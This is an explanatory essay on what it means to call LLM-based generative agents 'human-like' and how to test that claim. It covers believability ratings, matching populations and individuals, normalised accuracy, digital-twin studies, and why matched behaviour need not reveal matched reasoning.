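# Human-likeness in generative agents: what the claim means and how to test it beyond plausible behaviour

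## What it means to call an agent human-like

A generative agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to play a simulated person. It receives a description of someone, observes a situation, and answers or acts as that person might. Researchers use such agents to try out surveys, policies and products before asking real people, or instead of asking them. Researchers and companies often call the agents "human-like", but the word covers several different claims. It can mean that an agent sounds like a person, that it gives the answers real people gave, or that it gives those answers for reasons people hold. Either of the first two claims can be true of an agent when the next one is false.

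### How a generative agent works and what people use it for

Every agent starts from a persona, a description of the person it simulates. A persona can be a line of demographic details, a set of past survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. The program puts the persona in the prompt, the text given to the model, with an instruction to respond as that person would.

Many agents also have a memory. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of twenty-five characters, in which the program records in a plain-English log everything an agent observes. Before each action, it retrieves the entries that score highest on relevance, recency and importance and adds them to the prompt. From time to time the model condenses entries into broader conclusions, a step called reflection, and it also drafts plans for the day. These conclusions and plans go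 back into the log and shape later actions. The agent runs in a loop in which it observes, decides, acts and then observes the result. An agent that only fills in a questionnaire may need no memory beyond its persona, and its loop is a single pass per question.

Before language models, people who built simulations of society had to write each agent's decision rules by hand. A language model generates the behaviour itself, and *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) points out that a researcher can also ask the model what it weighed before it acted.

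There are a few kinds of use. Simulated survey respondents, or "silicon samples", answer questionnaires in place of the public. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces that name to Argyle and colleagues, who gave a model the demographic backgrounds of real people and recovered the spread of opinion in many subgroups. A digital twin represents one particular person. The startup Simile sells twins of consumers, and the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of them in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Simulated users talk to a chatbot so that its developers can test it without recruiting people. In model societies, researchers watch many agents interact in a shared setting. *CitySim* (2025), for instance, simulates the daily routines and movements of a city's residents.

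### A word that few papers define

Many works aim to build more human-like agents, but few define "human-like" or explain how to evaluate it, according to *Position* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that simulating society requires simulating thought, and that most work settles for behaviour that looks plausible. It proposes an alternative agent model, GenMinds, and a scheme for testing it, RECAP.

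The papers that do measure human-likeness do so in very different ways. *CitySim* had the language model GPT-4o rate thousands of its agents' actions and remarks on a five-point scale for resemblance to a human's. *HumT DumT* (2025) measures tone, because "I love you!" feels more human-like to many people than "2 + 2 = 4", although people write both. *HAL* (2026) uses 32 conversational traits, distilled from the reasons a language model gave when it judged which of two conversations involved only humans. *MirrorBench* (2026), a test for simulated users, combines the variety of an agent's vocabulary with a judge's ability to tell the agent from a person. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) trained small neural networks on records of people's choices in psychological tasks, then used them to score agents' choices in the same tasks. These measures could disagree about the same agent if it had a warm,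 chatty tone but made choices unlike any person's.

### The four parts of a complete claim

A complete claim that an agent is human-like specifies the agent, the people it resembles, the respect in which it resembles them, and the use for which the resemblance is close enough. A claim that omits any of these four cannot be checked, because changing any one of them can reverse the conclusion.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected a two-hour interview and survey answers from each of 1,052 American adults and built an agent for each participant. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. On questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used social science survey, agents with both interview and survey material chose the participant's own answer 72.8% of the time.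 When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, which is the test-retest ceiling, the practical upper limit for an agent.

How closely agents resemble people depends on how the agents are built and which behaviour is compared. With the same model and only demographic details in the persona, accuracy falls to 60.4%, close to the 59.3% achieved by predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone. In economic games with real money, adding interviews and surveys did not improve the agents' predictions. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people who played again. The agents' choices were also closer than the participants' to those of a purely rational player.

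A claim that an agent is human-like also has to specify which people it resembles. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that surveys of digital twins estimate American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, among them Republicans and Black adults. The claim also has to state whether it concerns one person, a group or an average. If half the tenants in a building love a proposal and half detest it, their average opinion may be mild support, and an agent that reproduces this average resembles none of them.

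How closely an agent must resemble people, and in what respects, depends on what it is used for. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) contrasts two uses of simulated debate. Forecasting how opinion will move requires evidence that the agents represent the population and respond to one another, while collecting the arguments that a society contains requires evidence that the generated arguments reflect views people hold. For empirical research, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) disregards how the data look and asks only whether simulated answers carry enough information to be useful. An accuracy figure, such as the 85 to 99% that Dina reports Simile claiming for its twins, means little without knowing whose answers the twins matched, on which questions, and what the client meant to do with them.

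### A tenant who opposes cameras

An invented example helps distinguish the meanings of "human-like". A landlord proposes surveillance cameras for the lobby and stairwells of a rented building. One tenant rates her support as 3 on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for). She also rates how much each reason matters to her from 1 to 5, giving privacy a 5, mistrust of the landlord a 4 and safety a 2. Her position and these weights together form her belief state, which is where she stands on the question at one moment and why.

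The landlord then promises to delete all footage after two days and to look at it only after an incident. The promise is an intervention, a deliberate change to one condition to see what else changes. The tenant's position moves from 3 to 5. The weight she gives privacy drops to 3, but mistrust stays at 4 because the landlord would still hold the recordings. This change in her position and weights is a belief update. Any explanation she gives along the way, aloud or in writing, is a reasoning trace, as is the text in which an agent sets out the considerations behind its answer.

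Her scales come from *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a study that asked real people about surveillance, healthcare and zoning and put almost the same two-day condition to them. It represents a belief state as a pair, *b* = (*s*, **w**), where *s* is the position and **w** the weights on the reasons. An update turns *b* into a new pair in response to new evidence.

One of the tenant's neighbours also answers 3. His reason is that the cameras will raise the rent, and the promise about footage does not change his answer.

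### Six senses of "human-like"

In the most outward sense, a human-like agent *seems human to observers*. This is usually called believability, the degree to which observers find the agent's behaviour convincing as a person's. Good evidence comes from people who interact with both the agent and a real person without knowing which is which. In the 557 paired conversations behind *HAL*, human judges identified the human 54.58% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A rating by another language model is weaker evidence because it doesn't record a person's impression. An agent that simulates the tenant passes if it writes like an irritated renter, even while welcoming the cameras. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, uses a similar outward sense. The definition in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* covers systems that provide "adaptive, human-like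 responses to user inputs" and can meet a user's social needs. It mentions anthropomorphic features and a relationship across multiple interactions, but a chatbot could fit that description without answering or reasoning as any actual person does.

When the claim is that agents *answer as a population does*, the test applies to the whole set of agents. If 60 of the building's 100 tenants oppose the cameras, about 60 of 100 agents should too, with a similar spread from mild to fierce and similar differences between groups, such as older and younger tenants. The evidence is behavioural fit, meaning how closely the agents' answers match those recorded from people. The tenant's own agent may take the landlord's side, provided that another agent's answer keeps the total the same. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that this test requires little of any single agent, because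 shuffling the predicted answers among the participants leaves the average and the spread unchanged.

If the agent should *answer as a named person does*, its answers must match that person's, and shuffling destroys that match. The tenant's agent has to answer 3, and it also has to match her answers to other questions that her persona does not already settle. Researchers can test this with answers that they withheld from the agent, comparing its score with two benchmarks: a guess that ignores who she is, and her own consistency when asked twice. The first, lower benchmark can be hard to beat. The interview-based agents of Park and colleagues beat it by about 13 points, but in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the average answer of the other participants predicted individuals better than the language model did. Ahn and colleagues also found that only 6 of 52 empirical papers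 that applied such simulated answers compared them person by person across several questions, while 35 checked only averages and 11 checked distributions.

The neighbour shows why someone might want an agent that *gives reasons as people do*. Kim and Boggust describe two teenagers who post nothing. One drafted a post and deleted it for fear of who would see it, while the other never thought of posting. A platform that wants to know whether its design silences people needs to tell them apart. Similarly, the tenant's agent must cite privacy and mistrust in roughly the proportions she does, and a complaint about the rent would be wrong even if the agent correctly answered 3. The test is to compare the agent's reasons with reasons collected from her or from people like her. For a population, the right members must also give each reason. Both sets of reasons can be unreliable. People have only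 partial access to their own reasons and tend to present them favourably, and a model's reasoning trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. Models also take reasons from the material they are given. In tests with descriptions of new products, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found a model repeating the intended selling points on behalf of respondents who had rejected them. An agent given the landlord's notice might similarly credit the tenant with a concern for safety that she barely has.

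An agent *changes beliefs as people do* if an intervention shifts its beliefs in the same way that it shifts theirs. To show this, researchers need to measure a person's beliefs before and after the intervention, then check whether the agent's change matches in direction, size and the reasons that shifted. After hearing the landlord's promise, the tenant's agent should raise its rating by about two points, give privacy less weight and give mistrust the same weight as before. It would fail if it jumped to 9 or just reworded its old objection. According to a position paper by Li and colleagues, most models respond to hypothetical changes by rewording their earlier answer. Researchers can also make the claim about groups only. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models reproduced several regularities in how people's ratings shift on average, but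 leaves open whether they reproduced any individual's shift.

In the most demanding sense, a human-like agent *computes as people do*, meaning that it reaches its output by the same kind of process as a person. This requirement is called computation matching. Perhaps the tenant softened because she checked the promise against her memory of an earlier landlord who let himself into her flat. Her agent would then have to make the same kind of check, and neither her answers nor her stated reasons can establish that it does. Testing this requires both experiments that reveal how people think and measurements inside the model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) attempts this. It gave people everyday questions about cause and effect, such as whether a glass breaks when someone bumps it off a table, and found that small and seemingly irrelevant details swayed their judgements. It then searched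 language models for neurons that respond to such details and for others that respond to the abstract structure of the problem.

### Which senses are independent

An agent can satisfy one of the six without satisfying those before it. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) describes, with some disbelief, the reasoning behind silicon sampling as he first heard it: language models have passed the Turing test, so they are indistinguishable from people, so one can question them in place of people. Nothing supports the inference from seeming human to answering as a population does. Either can hold without the other. For example, an agent could return every one of the tenant's answers as a bare numeral and strike any observer as a machine.

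Agents that exactly matched every member of a representative sample would also match the population's distribution of answers, but the reverse does not hold. Imperfect agents may not match the distribution, because their errors can lean in the same direction. In the study by Park and colleagues, the agents that reached 72.8% still showed less variety than the participants, though more than agents given only demographic personas.

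Group results also don't show how individuals decide. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had agents repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people in a network chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. They selected the model closest to the human average out of nine. Its agents reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. On a regular grid, however, the agents' individual rates of cooperation varied far less than people's (a standard deviation of 0.069 against 0.170), and the agents followed a different rule in responding to their neighbours' previous moves.

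An agent can match a person's reasons, answers or changes of belief without matching the other two. It may give the tenant's reasons of privacy, mistrust and safety and still settle on 6. It may start at 5 and rise to 7 on hearing the promise, which is the right change from the wrong starting point. Li and colleagues observed the reverse failure in HugAgent. The best models came within 7 to 9 points of people's own consistency when inferring a person's current belief, but fell further behind when predicting how an intervention would change it.

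Even matching a person's computation does not guarantee the other kinds of match. The same kind of process gives that person's answers only if it works from the same information. For example, a model that weighed promises exactly as people do would still misjudge the tenant if her persona didn't mention the earlier landlord.

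## Measuring human-likeness from behaviour: observers' ratings and matched answers

Researchers can test human-likeness from behaviour by asking observers how convincing an agent is, which measures believability, or by comparing its answers with people's answers, which measures behavioural fit. Neither method measures how the agent arrived at its behaviour.

### Believability from cartoons to Smallville

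The computer scientist Joseph Bates brought the idea of a believable agent into artificial intelligence in *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994). He borrowed it from Disney's animators, for whom a believable character is one that gives an illusion of life, so that the audience suspends its disbelief. Bates thought that such a character mainly had to show emotion, because an audience won't care about a character that doesn't seem to care about anything. The character doesn't have to be realistic or clever, so a cartoon mouse can be believable without resembling any actual person.

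Most of the later work concerned characters in video games such as *The Sims*, and nobody could write enough rules by hand to cover everything a player might do in an open world. In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed using language models to get round this problem when they built Smallville, the simulated town of twenty-five agents. They kept the old standard, likening their agents to Disney characters and saying that the agents' behaviour did not imply genuine agency.

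The researchers ran the town for two days of game time and then interviewed the agents. The interview had 25 questions, five in each of five categories: self-knowledge ("Give an introduction of yourself"), memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), plans, reactions ("Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?") and reflections, such as which recent acquaintance the agent would like to spend time with. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to everything in its memory. They then ranked five answers to one question from each category, from most to least believable.

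Four of the five answers came from versions of the software. One was the full agent, one lacked reflection, one lacked both reflection and planning, and one had no access to memory. The version without memory represented how researchers had built such agents until then. The fifth answer came from a crowdworker. The researchers hired one for each agent to watch the replay, read the agent's memory and answer in its voice. One of the researchers checked a sample answer from every worker and had four sets rewritten because they were incoherent or out of character.

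The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live has used to rank players. Two conditions with equal ratings should each win about half of the comparisons between them.

| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

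If the researchers kept TrueSkill's default settings, the full agent's lead of about 7 points over the crowdworkers means that an evaluator would prefer the agent's answer nearly nine times in ten. The 3 points that reflection adds correspond to about seven times in ten. Statistical tests on the rankings found significant differences between every pair of conditions except the crowdworkers and the version without memory. Park and colleagues also described the gap between the best and worst versions as eight standard deviations. A TrueSkill standard deviation expresses uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more people rank, so this figure doesn't measure how much better the answers read.

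The experiment is good evidence about the parts of the software. Without reflection, for example, an agent named Maria Lopez did not know what to give Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday, although the two had talked many times. With reflection, she suggested something related to his interest in mathematical music composition. The comparison probably made the reduced versions look slightly better than they were, since all of them drew on memories that the full agent had accumulated.

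### When an agent outranks a person

The crowdworkers' low rating is weaker evidence that the agents resemble people. Maria Lopez is an invented character who began as one paragraph of description, so there is no real Maria whose answers could be right. The crowdworker was a stranger who played her after watching a replay. Park and colleagues meant this comparison only to establish a basic level of competence, and said that it did not represent the best a human could do. They found that a language model with a good memory system plays a fictional character more convincingly than an online worker does.

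If evaluators could not tell an agent from a person, the two would get the same believability score. An agent that scores far above people must differ from them in some way that evaluators can detect and like. It may be more fluent, be more consistent or give more detail. Once an agent outscores people, a higher score therefore indicates that it fits the evaluators' idea of a person better but resembles the people in the comparison less.

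Some of the agents' mistakes were believable too. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist. Yuriko's mistake is easy to spot, but Isabella's sounds like ordinary small-town gossip, and only someone who checked the log would catch it. When an agent simulates a real person, there may be no log of that person's life to check.

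### Turing tests

In the usual form of the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran this test with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a somewhat introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without that persona, the figure was 36%. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 reached 56% with the persona, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

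Newer models have since replaced these, but the effect of the persona still matters for interpreting such results. A pass applies to a model playing a particular character, with particular judges and in conversations of a particular length, rather than to the model alone. A perfect imitation would tie with humans, so the 73% is too high, as the Smallville agents' lead was. The near-even result behind *HAL* is closer to a tie.

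These tests don't check whether any real person holds the agent's opinions, which may not matter for a game character but matters a great deal for a simulated survey respondent.

*A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a test that uses no judges. It argues that the Turing test cannot keep up with the number of new models, and that the challenges people devise for it bias the results. The framework compares the distribution of a model's behaviour with large collections of human behaviour from the web, in online shopping, open-topic questions and answers, and movement around cities. It measures rationality, consistency and diversity. A measure of diversity would detect that a thousand simulated shoppers had all bought the same popular kettle, which judges would miss if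 they rated each purchase separately, because each looks sensible on its own. Even the best model in the comparison differed significantly from real users.

The framework is still described as a test of believability, but it no longer depends on what an observer believes. It tests behavioural fit, and the main strength of such tests is that an agent can be wrong about something people actually did.

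### Matching a population

Researchers can express the match between agents and a population as one number. Suppose that 60% of tenants oppose a proposal, 25% are undecided and 15% support it, while for the agents representing them the figures are 70%, 10% and 20%. The differences are 10, 15 and 5 points. Half their sum is 15 points, so 15 in every hundred agents would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. Many reports give only the error on one figure, such as the percentage opposed, where the error in this example is 10 points.

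On familiar questions that error can be small. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a system called THESEUS for the survey firm Verasight. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by up to 12.8 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the pattern is plausible. Pollsters publish Trump's approval rating constantly, and a model trained on enough news can come close to the figure without simulating any respondents.

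Adding more agents does not solve this problem. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 agents to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a survey of people, a larger sample reduces the error that comes from picking unusual respondents by chance, but the agents' error comes mostly from the model, which is the same for every agent added.

### Matching one person: the interview study

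A simulated population's overall answers can match those of the real population even if every agent answers for the wrong person, so a digital twin needs a stricter test. The best-known one is the study of 1,052 Americans by Park, Zou and colleagues, which appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They have revised it more than once. An April 2026 revision is titled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses the newer model and contains the results given earlier.

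An AI conducted the interviews, following a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project. It asked first about the participant's life story, then about topics such as race and policing, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers gave each agent its participant's full transcript, then asked the agent and the participant the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey.

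In the 2024 version, the content of the interviews seemed to matter more than the participants' way of speaking. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the phrasing. It also fell little when agents received only a randomly chosen fifth of the transcript.

In 2024, agents built from interviews clearly outperformed agents built from answers to surveys and games, and Park and colleagues concluded that interviews were the more efficient source. By the April 2026 revision, the difference had nearly vanished. On General Social Survey questions withheld from the agents, those with interviews reached 83% of the participants' own consistency, compared with 82% for those with surveys, 86% for those with both and 74% for those with only demographic details. Once a model has enough information about someone in a given area,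 a different kind of information seems to add little.

### Normalised accuracy and its two ends

Those percentages are normalised accuracies, which allow for people's own inconsistency. A woman may say in May that the courts are too lenient and two weeks later that they are about right, without any real change of mind. If an agent loses a point for missing her first answer, it is failing a test that she would fail as well. Park and colleagues therefore divide the agent's accuracy by the person's own:

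normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's retest accuracy

In the 2024 version, the interview agents matched participants' answers 68.85% of the time and participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, giving a normalised accuracy of 68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85. The figures in the current version, 72.8% and 79.5%, give 0.92. A score of 1 means the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

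Here, an agent with a normalised accuracy of 0.85 got 69% of the answers right, not 85%. Random guessing would score 0.33 on the 2024 questions, because it would be right 27% of the time. In the current version, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.75. Every normalised accuracy on this survey should be compared with that 0.75.

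A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer (59.3%) and the participants' own consistency (79.5%) an agent closes. Agents with interviews and surveys close 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or about two thirds, which is still a substantial success. Agents with only demographic details close 1.1 points, or about a twentieth.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone answers "oppose" nine times in ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that always says "oppose" will match 90% of her answers, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10 (0.90/0.82). The agent scores above 1 because it leaves out her inconsistency. That helps with prediction but is wrong for a simulation that is supposed to be as inconsistent as people are.

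### The digital-twin mega-study

The interview study used established surveys and experiments, which may have been in the model's training data. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) added new ones. The researchers made a digital twin of each person in a panel of Americans by giving GPT-4.1 the person's earlier answers to 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 studies, on subjects from political attitudes to luxury goods and creativity. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes. The study later appeared in *Science Advances* as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. The published version had 1,784 participants, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

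Most outcomes were ratings on a scale, so Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between twin and person by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. A twin that is 3 points off on average on a scale from 1 to 10 therefore scores 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. The average across outcomes was 0.748. The same panel had scored 0.817 when it repeated an earlier set of tasks. Dividing 0.748 by 0.817 would give a normalised accuracy of 0.92, the same as for the interview agents.

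The coincidence illustrates how little we can learn from the ratio alone. Numbers picked at random from the scale scored 0.629 in this study, or 0.77 after the same division. Twins given only 14 demographic facts about a person were not significantly less accurate than twins given the person's answers to all 500 questions.

The extra information did help with a different measure. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which indicates whether people who scored higher than others had twins that also scored higher. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. This correlation is weak, but it was stronger than the one for demographic personas, and it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes.

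Accuracy and correlation can differ widely because they respond to different errors. For one outcome, a rating of lack of control, adding the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Most people's answers were evidently close together, so a twin's predictions could be nearly right for everyone without showing who scored above or below the rest.

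The interview study reported higher correlations, partly because it calculated them differently. Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlated them across people for each question. An agent can achieve a high correlation across questions just by predicting which statements most people agree with, but a high correlation across people requires predicting how their answers to the same question differ.

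The twins also had consistent biases. Peng and colleagues found them more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, and weaker on political questions than on social ones. The published paper lists five distortions, including stereotyping and "hyper-rationality". According to Scimex, a twin may answer like an average woman instead of the particular woman it represents. Twins were also more optimistic than people about technology and human behaviour. Park and colleagues saw a similar excess of rationality in economic games.

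GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one might do better. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, a specialised model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, but found its performance unsatisfactory.

### What a good average can hide

In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Other studies find that agents exaggerate the differences between groups. Both errors can be present even when the overall result is exactly right. In an invented example, 100 tenants of a building rate a proposal from 1 to 10, and anyone who answers 5 or less counts as opposed.

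| | 50 older tenants | 50 younger tenants | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 answer 2, 25 answer 8 | 25 answer 3, 25 answer 9 | Average 5.5, 50% opposed |
| Agents | All answer 4 | All answer 7 | Average 5.5, 50% opposed |

The agents have tripled the gap between the age groups, from 1 point to 3, and halved the standard deviation of the answers, from about 3.0 to 1.5. Both groups of tenants are divided, but the agents in each group all agree. Half of the older tenants oppose the proposal, for example, while all of their agents do. A landlord who looked only at the last column would miss these differences and think the simulation was perfect.

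The total variance in a set of answers is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. For the people here it is 9 + 0.25, and for the agents 0 + 2.25. Nearly all the real disagreement is between tenants of the same age, and the agents show none of it. The agents also match individuals poorly. They are off by 3 points on average, which is an accuracy of 0.67 by the distance measure, but an agent that answered 5.5 for everybody would score the same. The correlation between people's answers and their agents' answers is 0.16.

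In September 2026, the Pew Research Center found much the same pattern when it compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* indicates how large such errors can be. In the firm's first tests, simulated samples came within four points of the population's answers to common political questions, but the error within subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest.

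The direction of the errors can vary by subject. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven subjects including health, crime and employment. Depending on the subject, the models either exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups, and they rarily identified which groups differed most. Using the survey's average for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with low incomes or no work. Shrinking all the gaps by a fixed amount would therefore improve the estimates on some subjects and worsen them on others.

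An agent that always gives the most likely answer for a person of its description could produce both kinds of error. If 55% of older tenants and 45% of younger ones oppose a proposal, every older agent opposes it and every younger agent supports it, so a 10-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If the shares are 80% and 60%, all the agents oppose it and the 20-point gap disappears. Stereotypes in the training data could add to the exaggeration. It is uncertain how much each contributes in the studies above.

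For the same reason, matching individuals conflicts with matching a population. If 70% of people similar to a certain tenant are opposed, an agent that always says "opposed" is right 70% of the time. Agents that say it at random in 70% of cases reproduce the population's split but are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Peng and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next word and so removes most of the randomness from its answers. Guessing individuals well therefore means losing some variety, and a researcher has to decide which kind of match the work requires.

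Lost variety also distorts the results of experiments. In the 2024 version of the interview study, the agents and the participants took part in five published experiments. Both groups reproduced the same four results, and their effect sizes correlated at 0.98. That correlation depends heavily on one experiment with a very large effect in both groups, and across the other four it is about 0.75. The agents' effects were also much too large. In one experiment the standardised effect was 0.40 for people and 1.48 for agents, and in another it was 0.33 and 2.97. A standardised effect is the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of the answers, so agents that vary too little inflate it even when the difference is right.

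### The case for judging agents by prediction alone

Many users of generative agents want only a forecast, and for them behavioural fit may be the right test. The economist Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1953 that a theory can predict an expert billiards player's shots very well by assuming he solves the equations of motion, even though he does no such thing. On this view, a landlord can use an agent that reliably forecasts tenants' answers whether or not it thinks like a tenant, just as an insurer can use a mortality table that does not resemble a person.

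Some evidence supports such uses. Peng and colleagues estimated that a conventional machine learning method would need answers from about 180 participants in the new study to reach the same correlation as their twins, which needed none. In a study of simulated respondents from the company Electric Twin, the simulated answers fell within the same range as real people's on most questions, according to one of the researchers, Michael Muthukrishna, in CMOtech UK. The study proposes using simulated respondents for exploratory work before a larger survey of people. An approximate answer may be good enough for such work, because someone will check it.

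Judging agents by prediction alone does not require settling how they reason, but it is still a demanding standard. The forecast has to beat the cheapest alternative, which depends on what the user wants to know. For the average answer to a new question, the alternative may be a very small survey. The twins' averages in the mega-study were off by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues note that the average of about ten real people would be roughly as close. For an election, the alternative is the existing polls. In a test on 14 Senate races in 2026, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day.

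The forecasts must also be tested on the kinds of questions people will use them to answer. This is difficult because agents are most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet, and they are less accurate on those than on questions that pollsters ask often. If the landlord wants to know how many tenants will object to cameras at next week's meeting, the agents' accuracy on similar proposals in similar buildings is enough evidence. But if he wants to know which concession would win the tenants over, he is asking about a change that no one has responded to yet. Agents that answered every question correctly before the change may have done so for the wrong reasons, so they could still be wrong about its effect.

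## Why matching behaviour does not settle how an agent reasons

A generative agent can give the right answers for the wrong reasons because different processes can lead to the same answer. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence is not enough to show which of several explanations is correct.

1. Many different internal processes can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
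2. A behavioural test records only inputs and outputs.
3. Therefore, passing a behavioural test cannot show which of those processes an agent uses.

An agent that passes a behavioural test may reason exactly as the person does, but passing is not enough to show that it does.

"The same inputs" could mean the questions in one test or every question anyone could ask. If two processes agree only on the test questions, a further question may reveal the difference, but no behavioural test can tell them apart if they agree on every possible question.

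### Two agents that oppose the cameras

Imagine the landlord who wants to install cameras has two simulated tenants, each with a 0.7 probability of opposing them. One, the privacy agent, objects to having its comings and goings recorded. The other, the cost agent, expects the cameras to raise the rent.

The landlord cannot tell from the answers which agent gave them. If the runs are independent, the probability of getting *k* answers against the cameras in *n* runs is the same for both agents:

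P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(*n*−*k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The two agents are therefore equally likely to produce any given set of answers, and he could tell them apart no better with a million runs than with ten.

He then announces that he will keep footage for only two days. The privacy agent's probability of opposing the cameras falls to 0.4, while the cost agent's stays at 0.7. In 20 new runs, he should expect the privacy agent to oppose the cameras about 8 times and the cost agent 14 times. If he gets exactly 8 answers opposing them, the privacy agent is (0.4/0.7)^8 × (0.6/0.3)^12, or about 47, times as likely as the cost agent to produce that result.

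The announcement reduces opposition from 70% to 40% and wins him a majority if all his tenants resemble the privacy agent, but it has no effect if they all resemble the cost agent. A simulation with the wrong mix of agents could match the original poll perfectly and still lead him to choose the wrong concession.

### Three ways that behaviour hides reasons

Kim and Boggust describe three ways in which real people's behaviour can hide their reasoning. One is *missing actions*, where the reasoning leaves nothing to record. The teenager who deleted her draft was worried that two friends might screenshot it, but the platform's data looks the same for her as for the teenager who never thought of posting.

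*Ambiguous actions* are those that several reasons could explain. A junior employee may endorse a strategy because disagreeing seems dangerous, and a senior colleague may endorse it because they find it convincing. One pregnant woman may miss an automated health call because she shares a phone with her household, and another because she distrusts the caller. A campaign to build trust might help the second woman, but the first would still share a phone. The same reason can also lead to opposite actions. According to Kim and Boggust, fears about privacy drive both withdrawal and oversharing among teenagers.

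In *shifting composition*, the parts of a total change while the total stays the same. For example, 40 out of 100 teenagers might post every week in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 30 of them post for fun and 10 because their friends expect it, but by 2026 only 10 post for fun and 30 because their friends expect it. Agents that reproduced the posting rate and reasons of 2024 would still match the rate in 2026, but they would have the wrong reasons for half of the teenagers who post.

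An intervention can reveal some of these differences. If the platform let users hide a post from chosen friends, the teenager who deleted her draft might publish the next one, while the one who never thought of posting would probably still not post. Kim and Boggust also want researchers to compare agents' stated reasons with people's, a standard they call representational adequacy.

### Why convincing role-play is weak evidence

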